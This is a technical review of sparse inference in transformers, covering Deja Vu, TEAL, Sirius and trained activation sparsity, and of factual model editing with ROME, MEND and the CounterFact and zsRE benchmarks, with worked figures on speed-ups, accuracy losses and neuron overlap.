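# Sparse inference and model editing in transformers: what has been demonstrated and what remains open

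## How a transformer computes, and what sparse inference and model editing mean

Large language models such as the GPT series are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed and tested on translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). These models consist mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Normally the computer uses all of them for every word the model produces. Sparse inference means running the model with only a small part of its parameters, or of the preceding text, for each word. Model editing means altering a small part of the model to change one specific thing it has learned, such as a fact or a behavior. People use sparse inference to save time and money, and model editing to correct mistakes without retraining. Both are based on the suspicion that, for any given input, most of the network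 has little effect on the output.

### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in many editing experiments, has 48 layers. After the last layer, the transformer converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

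Each layer adds something to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention block and $m$ from its feed-forward layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. To leave a component out is to drop one term from a sum, and if the term is small the total barely moves.

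Attention is the only place where information passes between positions. Each attention block contains several parallel heads. For each position, a head assigns a weight to every token so far and returns a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. At the end of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", one head might put most of its weight on the name and another on the word "tongue".

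The feed-forward layer (MLP is the other common name) handles each position separately. The original version, as Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes it without bias terms, is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1)\,W_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector $x$, typically to four times its length. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, or ReLU, turns every negative number into zero, and $W_2$ returns the result to the original length. A neuron is one unit of the wide hidden layer, together with its incoming and outgoing weights. When its activation is zero, it adds nothing to the output.

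Most current models use a gated layer with three matrices:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW_g) \odot xW_u\big)\,W_d$$

Here $W_g$ (the gate) and $W_u$ (the up-projection) both expand $x$. The layer applies $\text{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, also known as SiLU, to the gate's output and multiplies the result entry by entry with the up-projection's output. $W_d$ then projects the product back down. To offset the third matrix, Shazeer cut the hidden layer from 3,072 neurons to 2,048, which kept the model's size and amount of arithmetic the same. The gated model still predicted held-out text better, with a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 against 1.677. Shazeer offered no explanation except "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

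The switch from ReLU to Swish complicated sparse inference. For an input of −5, ReLU returns exactly 0, while Swish returns about −0.03. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern models therefore have no strict zeros to skip, although many of their activations are close to zero. Skipping neurons in these models requires choosing a threshold below which an activation's magnitude is small enough to ignore.

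Research on both sparse inference and model editing focuses mostly on feed-forward layers because they hold most of the parameters. For a vector of length $d$, a standard transformer layer has about $4d^2$ weights in attention and $8d^2$ in the feed-forward part. In larger models, the feed-forward part accounts for over two thirds of the parameters and over 80% of the arithmetic, according to *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026).

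### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Neuron by neuron, the plain layer is a weighted sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

with $k_i$ the incoming and $v_i$ the outgoing weights of neuron $i$. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read this as a memory. The layer compares $x$ with every key $k_i$, and the better the match, the more of the value $v_i$ goes into the output. The analogy was not new (according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Vaswani and colleagues had already mentioned it), but Geva and colleagues went on to ask what such a memory would contain.

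"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. Graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated each key most and found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top word was the one that followed the key's best-matching passage. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small share of the neurons. In at least about 68% of examples, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. Even if we interpret a layer as a memory,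 it usually blends hundreds of entries rather than looking up one.

The key-value memory is an interpretation of the network. The sum above holds for any two-layer network of this form, whatever weights it has learned, so the claim that its terms hold retrievable knowledge needs separate support. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces the key-value memory as "one interpretation", and Cetin and colleagues call it a "mental model".

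The vocabulary also shifts between papers. For Geva and colleagues a key is a fixed set of weights belonging to one neuron. For Meng and colleagues a key is the whole vector of hidden activations that enters the output matrix for a particular input, and the value is the vector that the matrix returns for it. Editing methods that build on their work keep their usage. (Attention has keys and values of its own, which have nothing to do with these.)

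### Four kinds of sparsity, and why skipping weights can save time

Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's activations that are zero, or small enough to treat as zero, for a given token. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. If 1,024 are active, activation sparsity is 75%, and the next token may activate a different 1,024. Contextual sparsity extends the idea to attention heads. A 2023 system called Deja Vu is based on the finding that a small set of neurons and heads, which varies with the input, gives nearly the same output as the whole model.

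Weight sparsity does not depend on the input. If 900,000 of the weights in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix are exactly zero, its weight sparsity is 90%, and the same 100,000 nonzero weights are used for every token. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse by architecture, because a router sends each token to a few of many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts. With 64 experts of equal size and two per token, each token uses about 3% of the expert weights. With context sparsity, a model uses only part of the earlier text. A model that attends to 2,000 of the 100,000 tokens before the current one uses 2% of its context. It avoids reading the stored vectors for the other tokens but still uses the same weights.

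When a model generates text for one user, sparse inference usually saves time by reducing how much the chip reads from memory, rather than how much arithmetic it does. The model produces one token at a time, and without sparse inference the chip must read every weight for each token, using it for only one multiplication and one addition. Take a model of 6 billion parameters at two bytes each, on a chip that reads 2 terabytes per second and performs 300 trillion operations per second (round figures for a data-centre GPU of the early 2020s). For each token, reading the 12 gigabytes of weights takes 6 milliseconds, while the 12 billion operations take 0.04 milliseconds. Leaving weights unread therefore saves time roughly in proportion to their number.

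The gain shrinks when the chip serves many users at once, because it can read each weight once for many tokens, and a neuron that is idle for one token may be active for another. The program also has to know which neurons to skip before it fetches their weights. In a gated layer, computing the gate alone takes about a third of the layer's work, as Szatkowski and colleagues note. GPU makers also optimise their hardware for dense blocks of numbers, so sparse routines often run slower than dense ones even though they do far less arithmetic.

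### What counts as a successful edit

Developers may want to edit a model to correct an outdated answer without changing its other answers. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that may still output Theresa May as the British prime minister. In experiments, researchers often insert a false fact instead, because any trace of it in the model's answers must then come from the edit.

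A common example of model editing concerns the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The model should complete the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit is meant to change this to "English". Researchers use three measures to judge how well the edit worked.

- **Efficacy** is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt that the editor used.
- **Generalisation** is how often the new answer also appears for paraphrases, such as "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language".
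- **Specificity** is how far answers to prompts outside the edit stay as they were. "The native language of Montesquieu is" should still lead to "French".

(Mitchell and colleagues call them reliability, generality and locality.)

The Darrieux edit comes from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built. Each record has two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects for which the original answer is true. For Darrieux, these subjects are Montesquieu, Léon Blum, François Bayrou and other French speakers. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because an edit is most likely to also change the model's answers about similar subjects.

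CounterFact's main scores compare just two probabilities. The edit counts as effective if the model now rates "English" above "French", and a neighbour counts as intact if the model still rates "French" above "English". Unedited GPT-2 XL therefore already scores 22.2% on efficacy and only 78.1% on specificity. One result for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, shows why a single measure is not enough. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact, it reached 100% efficacy and 96.6% generalisation, but its specificity fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. In the example, the fine-tuned model would most likely rate "English" above "French" for Montesquieu and Blum too.

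The neighbourhood prompts can also miss damage. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put each record's edited fact, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English.", in front of its neighbourhood prompts. One method they tested was ROME, which rewrites one fact with one matrix update. On GPT-J, its specificity was 79% with the original prompts and 33% with the longer ones. The longer prompts explain part of that drop, since the unedited model also fell from 83% to 63%, but the edit accounts for much of the rest.

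The older dataset, zsRE, is based on *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which turned the extraction of facts from text into question answering. Its facts are true. One record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58 was commissioned (1958), a rephrased version of it, and an unrelated question, about the end of an Australian strike called the Wave Hill walk-off, to test specificity. This test is easy to pass because the questions are so distant from the edited fact. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, the unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly, and every edited version scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, including versions that did badly on CounterFact's neighbours. Both datasets are still used, for instance in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026).

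### The families of editing methods

Locate-then-edit methods, of which ROME is the best known, select a layer and token position thought to carry the fact and compute a weight change there. Other methods train a separate network to produce the weight change. Some leave the weights alone and store corrections outside the model, with a component that checks whether any of them applies to a new input. Prompting puts the new fact in the model's context without changing the model. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) includes such a prompt for Darrieux, with many worked examples showing when a newly stated mother tongue should change an answer and when it should not. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training, either on the edit itself or on many generated documents that treat the claim as true. Fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, as happened with GPT-J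 above.

MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, is the standard case of a trained editor. It starts from the gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning would push the weights. For a matrix of $d \times d$ weights the gradient has $d^2$ entries, or 100 million when $d$ is 10,000, and a network that maps one such object to another would be enormous. But for one token the gradient is the product of two vectors, $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the matrix's input and $\delta$ measures how the error responds to its output. MEND's small networks therefore need to handle only $2d$ numbers. They turn $u$ and $\delta$ into new vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, and the edit is

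$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\, \tilde\delta\, \tilde u^\top$$

with a learned step size $\alpha$. During training, MEND's networks pay a penalty when the edited model misses a paraphrase and another when its predictions on a randomly chosen input shift.

Once trained, MEND is fast. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports 98 seconds for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, against more than 12 hours for ROME. Its weak point is specificity. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues measured 99.1% efficacy, 65.4% generalisation and 37.9% specificity. When they trained MEND on CounterFact itself, generalisation rose to 97.0% but specificity fell to 5.5%. The penalty on random inputs may have done so little to protect neighbouring facts because a random input is rarely a close neighbour of the edited fact.

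Montesquieu's mother tongue is the hard case for every family of methods, since the model may well use many of the same weights for him as for Darrieux. Sparse inference means finding the few parameters that a given input needs, while an editor wants to change a few parameters and leave everything else unchanged. If a model needs only a few parameters for a given input, can changing a few parameters affect only what the editor intended?

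## Deja Vu: skipping most of a 175-billion-parameter model

*Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point for the claim that a large language model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how many attention heads and feed-forward neurons a given input needs, then built a system that skips the rest. They worked mainly with OPT-175B, which Meta AI released in May 2022 (model card in *OPT*, 2022). The model has 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads and a feed-forward layer of 49,152 neurons (*μ-MoE*, 2025).

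Earlier work mostly relied on pruning, which deletes weights permanently. Pruning often requires retraining, which is impractical for a model of this size, and a model pruned for one task may lose the ability to learn other tasks from examples in its prompt. Pruning also may not make the model faster. SparseGPT could remove 60% of a model's weights, but the resulting zeros were scattered through the matrices, and the GPU ran no faster. Deja Vu instead keeps every weight and selects which whole neurons and attention heads to use for each token.

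### The two-pass test

The test runs the model twice on the same input. The first pass uses the whole model, and the researchers record which heads and neurons produce large outputs. The second pass uses only those heads and neurons. If both passes give similar predictions, the omitted parts had little effect on the predictions for that input.

Liu and colleagues ran the test on OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters, using datasets such as OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). On average they could leave out up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons. They put the total at around 85%, which would mean that each token needs about a seventh of the parameters. (Feed-forward layers hold twice as many parameters as attention in this model, so 80% and 95% should really combine to 90%.)

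The result for neurons is less surprising than the one for attention heads, because OPT's neurons use ReLU, which sets many activations to exactly zero, and attention heads have no such function. Liu and colleagues looked at three heads as the model processed a sentence about a fruit shipping company that offers "vehicle options like car and", where the next word should be "truck". Two of the heads put most of their weight on "like" and "shipping", while the third spread its weight fairly evenly over the sentence. Leaving out heads that spread their weight evenly did not affect the prediction.

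The choice of neurons and heads also depends on the surrounding text. When Liu and colleagues chose them using only the token's initial vector, before attention had added information from other tokens, accuracy fell even at 50% sparsity.

### Choosing neurons before computing them

The two-pass test saves no time, since the first pass computes everything. To save time, a system must choose a set $S$ of neurons in advance and compute only

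$$\text{FFN}_S(x) = \sum_{i \in S} \text{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The neurons worth keeping are those whose incoming weights $k_i$ have a large inner product with $x$. Finding them is a standard search problem, but the usual tools take much longer than running the feed-forward layer itself. One took over 10 milliseconds and another over 4, while the layer takes only 0.2.

Deja Vu instead gives each block a predictor, a small two-layer neural network that takes in the current vector and scores each neuron or head. To train the predictors, Liu and colleagues ran the full model on 500 random samples of web text and labelled each neuron or head by whether its output passed a threshold. The neuron predictors were over 99% accurate in the early layers and about 93% in the last.

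Attention heads store a key and value for each token so that later tokens can use them. If the model skips a head for one token but uses it for a later one, the earlier token's key and value are missing. Deja Vu therefore saves the earlier token's input vector and computes the missing key and value when a later token needs them.

Even a fast predictor would slow the model down if every block had to wait for it, so Deja Vu predicts one step ahead. While an attention block runs, a predictor uses that block's input to choose neurons for the feed-forward layer that follows. While the feed-forward layer runs, another predictor chooses attention heads for the next layer. This works because each block adds a short vector to a much longer running sum, so the sum's direction barely changes. From the second layer of OPT-175B onwards, the cosine similarity between the sums at consecutive layers is around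 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

The last part of the system is the kernels, the programs that run on the GPU. An ordinary program would read the selected weights, write them to a new location and read them again to multiply, which takes three memory transfers instead of one. Deja Vu's kernels select and multiply in a single step. A GPU reads memory in blocks of about 128 bytes, so fetching one isolated number takes as long as fetching the whole block. Liu and colleagues therefore rearranged the weight matrices to store each neuron's weights together. With these changes, the sparse feed-forward layer ran faster than the dense one when it used up to 80% of the neurons.

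### From a sevenfold saving to a twofold speed-up

With predictors, average accuracy held up only to about 75% sparsity, which limits the possible speed-up to a factor of four. This is less than the sevenfold speed-up suggested by using a seventh of the parameters, because the two-pass test picks neurons with full knowledge of their outputs, while predictors sometimes pick the wrong ones.

The rest of the loss comes from work that sparsity does not reduce. The table's first column gives Liu and colleagues' measurements of how long each part of the model takes per token on eight A100 GPUs. The other columns are calculated by assuming that the time for feed-forward layers and attention falls exactly in proportion to the weights skipped.

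| Milliseconds per token | Full model | 75% skipped | 85% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 19 | 4.75 | 2.85 |
| Attention | 13 | 3.25 | 1.95 |
| Communication between GPUs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Speed-up | 1× | 2.5× | 3.1× |

A model that skipped all its attention and feed-forward work would still need 8 milliseconds per token, so it could be at most five times as fast. Skipping about 75% of that work would ideally make it about 2.5 times as fast. *Deja Vu* reports a measured speed-up of 1.8 to 2 times over FasterTransformer, Nvidia's optimised library, although the abstract gives the figure as "over 2×". The predictors' work and some remaining inefficiency in the sparse kernels probably account for the shortfall. The paper also reports a speed-up of 4.8 to 6 times over the widely used Hugging Face software, but much of that gain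 comes from the slower baseline.

Accuracy hardly changed at 75% sparsity. It fell from 80.9% to 80.2% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and from 75.8% to 75.3% on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage. The saving depends heavily on the model. For BLOOM, which does not use ReLU, Liu and colleagues skipped only 30% of the neurons.

### What happens when requests share a batch

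Deja Vu's main speed measurements are for one request at a time. When a server processes requests in a batch, it can skip only the neurons that none of the batch's tokens use. If each token used a random 5% of the neurons, a batch of 16 tokens would leave 44% of them unused, and a batch of 64 would leave only 4%.

Liu and colleagues found that the number of active neurons grew more slowly than the batch size, and took this as a sign that some neurons are active for many inputs. Slower growth alone is weak evidence, because random choices also overlap. Sixteen random sets, each containing 5% of the neurons, would together cover about 56% of them, compared with 80% if no sets overlapped. They suggested grouping similar inputs in the same batch to keep more neurons idle.

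In *Polar Sparsity*, Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) measured how batching affects sparsity in OPT-66B. In the early layers, where a token activates under 1% of the neurons on average, most neurons stayed idle even in large batches. In the deeper layers, the tokens in a batch together activated many more neurons. Replacing the activation function of Llama-2-7B with ReLU made the model highly sparse for a single token, but this sparsity fell quickly with batching.

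Shrestha and colleagues therefore turned to attention heads. Requests in a batch share the same feed-forward weights, but each has its own stored keys and values, so skipping a head for one request saves memory reads regardless of which heads the others need. Attention also takes a larger share of the total time as batches grow. Their system avoids Deja Vu's problem of missing entries by computing keys and values for every head, but it reads them only for the selected heads. On OPT-66B, with about 30% of the heads active, it ran 1.66 times as fast as the full model for a single request and 2.2 times as fast for a batch of 64.

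That gain came with some loss of accuracy. OPT-66B's average over nine tests fell by one percentage point, and Llama-2-7B's, with half its heads active, fell by 1.4 points. The average hides a larger loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Llama-2-7B fell from 41.8% to 35.6%. In large batches, the system saves work mostly by reading less stored text, so its success is weak evidence about whether a model needs only a few of its weights.

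The problem with weights persists. *Vortex* (Shan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still describes the benefit of skipping individual activations as limited in practice to a batch size of one. It proposes a new hardware design aimed at batches of fewer than 16.

### Small errors in long answers

In most of the tests in *Deja Vu*, the model chooses between given answers or predicts a single word. *Sirius* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested contextual sparsity on longer answers, using newer Llama models and two later methods. The coarse method chooses one set of neurons for each prompt and keeps it for the whole answer, while the fine method chooses a new set for each token. Both skipped half the neurons in the feed-forward layers.

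On summarisation and questions about a given text, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did about as well as before. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 75.5% to 38.6% with the coarse method and 58.7% with the fine one. On HumanEval, which tests programming, it fell from 56.0% to 20.7% with the coarse method and 45.7% with the fine one. With about half its parameters active, Llama-3-70B-Instruct did worse on GSM8K than the full 8B model, despite using several times as many parameters.

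Zhou and colleagues found that the sparse model usually followed the same reasoning as the full one until it made a small mistake, such as a wrong multiplication, and carried the error through to the end. Skipping neurons had a large effect on only a few tokens. When the full model checked the coarse method's output and replaced the least likely tokens, about 11% of the total, accuracy returned to its original level.

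Those tokens are hard to identify in advance because the sparse model is often confident when it is wrong. Zhou and colleagues' correction system, Sirius, therefore has the full model check the output at regular intervals, for instance every 16 tokens. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 36% to 71%, compared with 76% for the full model. The checks also used up much of the time saved. On an A100 GPU, the full model took 13.3 milliseconds per token, the sparse model 9.6 and the corrected model 11.1.

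Zhou and colleagues did not test OPT-175B, so their results do not show that Deja Vu would fail in the same way on that model. They found that better-trained models lost more performance than weaker ones of similar size, so OPT may lose less. Still, "nearly the same output" in a test of single predictions does not guarantee nearly the same answer after a hundred tokens.

### Sparse use does not imply separate storage

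Even if a token uses only 5% of a layer's neurons, other inputs may use all of those neurons too. Sparse activation therefore doesn't show that the knowledge behind the token is stored only in those neurons, or that an editor could change them without affecting other inputs. Liu and colleagues themselves note that parameters skipped for one example might serve others.

A simple calculation shows how much sharing to expect. Take an OPT-175B layer with $N = 49{,}152$ neurons, and suppose each input uses a random 5% of them ($p = 0.05$). One input then uses $Np \approx 2{,}458$ neurons, and two inputs share

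$$Np^2 \approx 123$$

Each neuron is active for about 500 of every 10,000 inputs. On average, $Np(1-p)^m$ neurons are active for one input and inactive for $m$ others. That is about 15 neurons when $m = 100$ and fewer than one when $m = 200$. A layer can therefore be 95% sparse for every input and still have almost no neurons that are active for only one input.

The 5% figure also applies to a single token, while an edit concerns a whole prompt. In a 20-token prompt, a neuron with a 5% chance of activating at each position has a 64% chance of activating at least once.

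Tokens share more active neurons than they would by chance. *PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2023) recorded neuron activity in OPT-30B over about a million tokens of Wikipedia. In one feed-forward layer, 26% of the neurons accounted for 80% of all activations. The most active 20% of neurons overlapped by more than 90% across different kinds of task. PowerInfer uses this pattern to run large models on a home computer, keeping the most active neurons on the GPU and leaving the rest to the slower CPU.

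For someone editing the model, the same pattern means that inputs share more neurons. If the OPT-175B layer had the proportions that Song and colleagues found, a busy neuron would activate for about 1,540 of the 10,000 inputs and a quiet one for about 135. Two inputs would then share about 309 neurons instead of 123, assuming that neurons within each group still activate at random. An editor could try to change only the quiet neurons, but even these would each activate for many inputs besides the intended one.

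Stricter sparsity reduces the overlap. If a random 1% of neurons were active for each input, two inputs would share only about five active neurons. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) describes the same trend in real models, where different inputs activate less similar sets of neurons as sparsity rises. It treats this as a problem because the model's internal representations become unstable.

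*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) identified 5,351 neurons in OPT-66B that respond almost exclusively to one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word. One responds to "weather" and another to "school". But these make up only about 0.2% of the model's 2.4 million feed-forward neurons, and changing the "weather" neuron could affect any sentence that contains the word. In some early layers, over 70% of neurons never activated across a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. (Shrestha and colleagues report that nearly all neurons in OPT's early layers became active in a simulated batch of 10,000 samples, which is hard to reconcile with this.) In the second half of the network, every neuron was active at least some of the time. Voita and colleagues suggest that these layers represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so they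 cannot have a separate neuron for each one.

In a ReLU model, sparsity guarantees that changing a neuron's outgoing weights has no effect on a text if the neuron's activation is zero at every position in that text. Similar inputs probably use many of the same neurons, so the prompts closest to the edit, such as the one about Montesquieu, are probably the least likely to meet this condition. Liu and colleagues suggest grouping similar inputs in a batch, which can only help if the inputs overlap in this way.

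## Activation sparsity in newer models: thresholds, training and real speed

Deja Vu did best on OPT, whose ReLU neurons output exactly zero for negative inputs. Most newer models use the Swish function, which gives small negative outputs instead, the lowest being about −0.28 for an input near −1.28. These outputs are not always negligible, so a program that skipped every neuron with a negative input would drop some that matter and keep some positive ones with much smaller outputs.

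Developers can restore sparsity by treating a finished model's small activations as zero, or by training the model to produce real zeros. Some have combined the two approaches by replacing Swish with ReLU in an existing model and continuing its training, but this can take hundreds of billions of tokens.

### A threshold for finished models

TEAL, which Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, introduced, needs no training. (This is James Liu, not the Zichang Liu of Deja Vu.) It sets to zero every activation whose magnitude is at or below a threshold $t_p$. For a target sparsity $p$ and a vector with $n$ entries, the threshold satisfies

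$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(|x_i| \le t_p) = p$$

For 40% sparsity, the threshold is the magnitude that 40% of activations do not exceed, measured beforehand on generic text. Setting those activations to zero does little damage because activations cluster around zero. Inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, they roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak. In an exact Laplace distribution, the 40% of entries with the smallest magnitudes would make up about 9% of the total magnitude.

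Deja Vu skips neurons and heads, while TEAL skips entries in the vector that enters each weight matrix. If entry $i$ is zero, column $i$ of the matrix has no effect and the GPU doesn't have to read it. TEAL does this for all seven matrices in a layer, four in attention and three in the feed-forward part, so none of them has to be extremely sparse. An earlier method, CATS, thresholded only the gate's output. To reach 40% sparsity across Llama-2-7B, it had to zero out about 90% of the neurons, which raised perplexity (roughly, the effective number of choices for the next token) from 5.07 to 43.8, compared with 5.22 for TEAL.

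The table gives average accuracy on six tests, and the speed of Llama-3-8B on two GPUs when it generates text for one user.

| Sparsity | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, Llama-3-70B | 8B speed, A6000 | 8B speed, A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1% | 80.4% | 1× | 1× |
| 25% | 67.7% | 80.2% | 1.22× | 1.11× |
| 40% | 66.2% | 79.3% | 1.42× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 1.63× | 1.33× |
| 65% | 52.6% | 73.1% | not reported | not reported |

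At 50% sparsity, the 8B model lost 4.7 points, while Llama-2-7B, an older model of similar size trained on less text, lost only 2.2. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern when they skipped neurons in better-trained models, so results on older models probably make the method look better than it is.

The speeds depend on processing one request at a time, as Deja Vu's did. In one feed-forward matrix of Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues could remove about 60% of the inputs for a single request. For a batch of four, they could remove only about 38% at the same error.

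### How much sparsity a model tolerates

TEAL's thresholds come from sample text, and activations on another task may differ. Szatkowski and colleagues avoided this problem with a top-p rule that uses only the current vector. It keeps entries in order of decreasing magnitude until they account for at least a fraction $p$ of the vector's total magnitude, and sets the rest to zero.

The magnitudes of the vector (4, −2.5, 1.5, −1, 0.5, 0.3, −0.1, 0.1) add up to 10. With $p = 0.8$, the rule keeps the fewest entries whose magnitudes add up to at least 8. The first three add up to exactly 8, so it drops the other five, which gives a sparsity of 62.5%. If all eight entries had a magnitude of 1.25, it would keep seven, for a sparsity of 12.5%.

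Szatkowski and colleagues tried many values of $p$ to find each model's critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. For example, a model that scores 70% must stay at or above 69.3%. They sparsified activations only in feed-forward layers and averaged results over nine tests, mostly multiple-choice or short-answer.

Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size. For the hidden activations of Gemma 3, it was 50% at 1 billion parameters, 59% at 4 billion, 69% at 12 billion and 74% at 27 billion. In Llama 3, it rose from 44% at 1 billion to 52% at 8 billion. The trend was less regular in Qwen2.5, where critical sparsity was 71% at 3 billion but only 66% at 32 billion. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that larger frontier models will be sparser still, extrapolating from models of at most 32 billion parameters.

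These figures overstate the possible saving, because computing the hidden activations to find the small ones already takes about two thirds of the layer's work. Reducing that work too requires a predictor like Deja Vu's. When Szatkowski and colleagues instead dropped entries from the inputs to all three feed-forward matrices, as TEAL does, critical sparsity was 66% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and 35% for the 1-billion-parameter model.

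The tolerable level also varied by task. Models usually tolerated more sparsity on easier tests, but this pattern was not reliable enough to predict the level for a new task. In LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by gradually filling in a masked passage, critical sparsity ranged from 51% on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) to 83% on PIQA. Thresholds or predictors tuned on one kind of text may therefore fail on another. An average of 99% can also hide a larger loss on one of the nine tests.

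On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B tended to give longer answers as sparsity increased, until some exceeded the length limit. The model's score fell, and longer answers would also offset some of the time saved per token.

### Dividing the sparsity among matrices

Some matrices tolerate more missing inputs than others. TEAL tests this directly, raising the sparsity of whichever matrix adds the least error until it reaches the target for the layer. ActTail, the method of Hou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ActTail*, estimates it from the weights alone. For each matrix $W$ it computes the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies different directions, and fits a curve $\lambda^{-\alpha}$ to their distribution. A small $\alpha$ means that a few directions dominate, which Hou and colleagues take as a sign of well-learned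 structure. The sparsity of each matrix is

$$s = \eta\left[\frac{\alpha - \alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min}}(s_2 - s_1) + s_1\right]$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ set how unequal the shares are and $\eta$ scales them to the overall target. Matrices with a small $\alpha$ lose fewer inputs. (One passage of the paper argues for the opposite, but the formula and the rest of the text agree.)

ActTail improves on a version of TEAL mostly at sparsity levels where the model is already unusable. At 80% sparsity, it cut the perplexity of Llama-2-7B by 22%, from 36.4 to 28.4, compared with 5.1 for the full model. At 60%, where the model still works reasonably well, perplexity was 5.86 with ActTail and 5.94 with the version of TEAL.

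### Training the zeros in

In March 2026, researchers at Sakana AI and NVIDIA took the other route. Cetin and colleagues trained gated models from scratch with ReLU in place of Swish, and added a penalty on the hidden activations to the usual prediction loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \frac{\lambda}{LMN}\sum_{l,\,m,\,n} |h_{lmn}|$$

Here $h_{lmn}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ for token $m$, and the sum runs over all $L$ layers, $M$ tokens and $N$ neurons, so the penalty is $\lambda$ times the average size of an activation. This L1 penalty grows in proportion to each activation's size. It pushes small activations toward zero as hard as large ones, so activations that contribute little become exactly zero. A squared penalty would push less as an activation shrank, leaving many small nonzero values.

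The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons per layer. With ReLU alone, about 911 were active for an average token, which is 84% sparsity. Cetin and colleagues describe this as "more than 20% sparsity", which is correct but well below the measured figure. With the penalty at its recommended strength, $\lambda = 2 \times 10^{-5}$, only 29 were active, or 0.5%.

| Parameters | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Change in forward speed | Change in training speed |
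|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

Part of the 2-billion model's gain in training speed comes from using the memory that sparsity freed to process more text at once.

The table compares the sparse model with a dense ReLU model. A Swish model of 1.5 billion parameters, which is closer to what developers would otherwise build, scored 47.1%, 0.9 points above the sparse model. There is also not much room to strengthen the penalty. Raising it by half, to $3 \times 10^{-5}$, lowered accuracy to 44.8% in one of the paper's comparisons, although the main text reports essentially no drop up to this strength.

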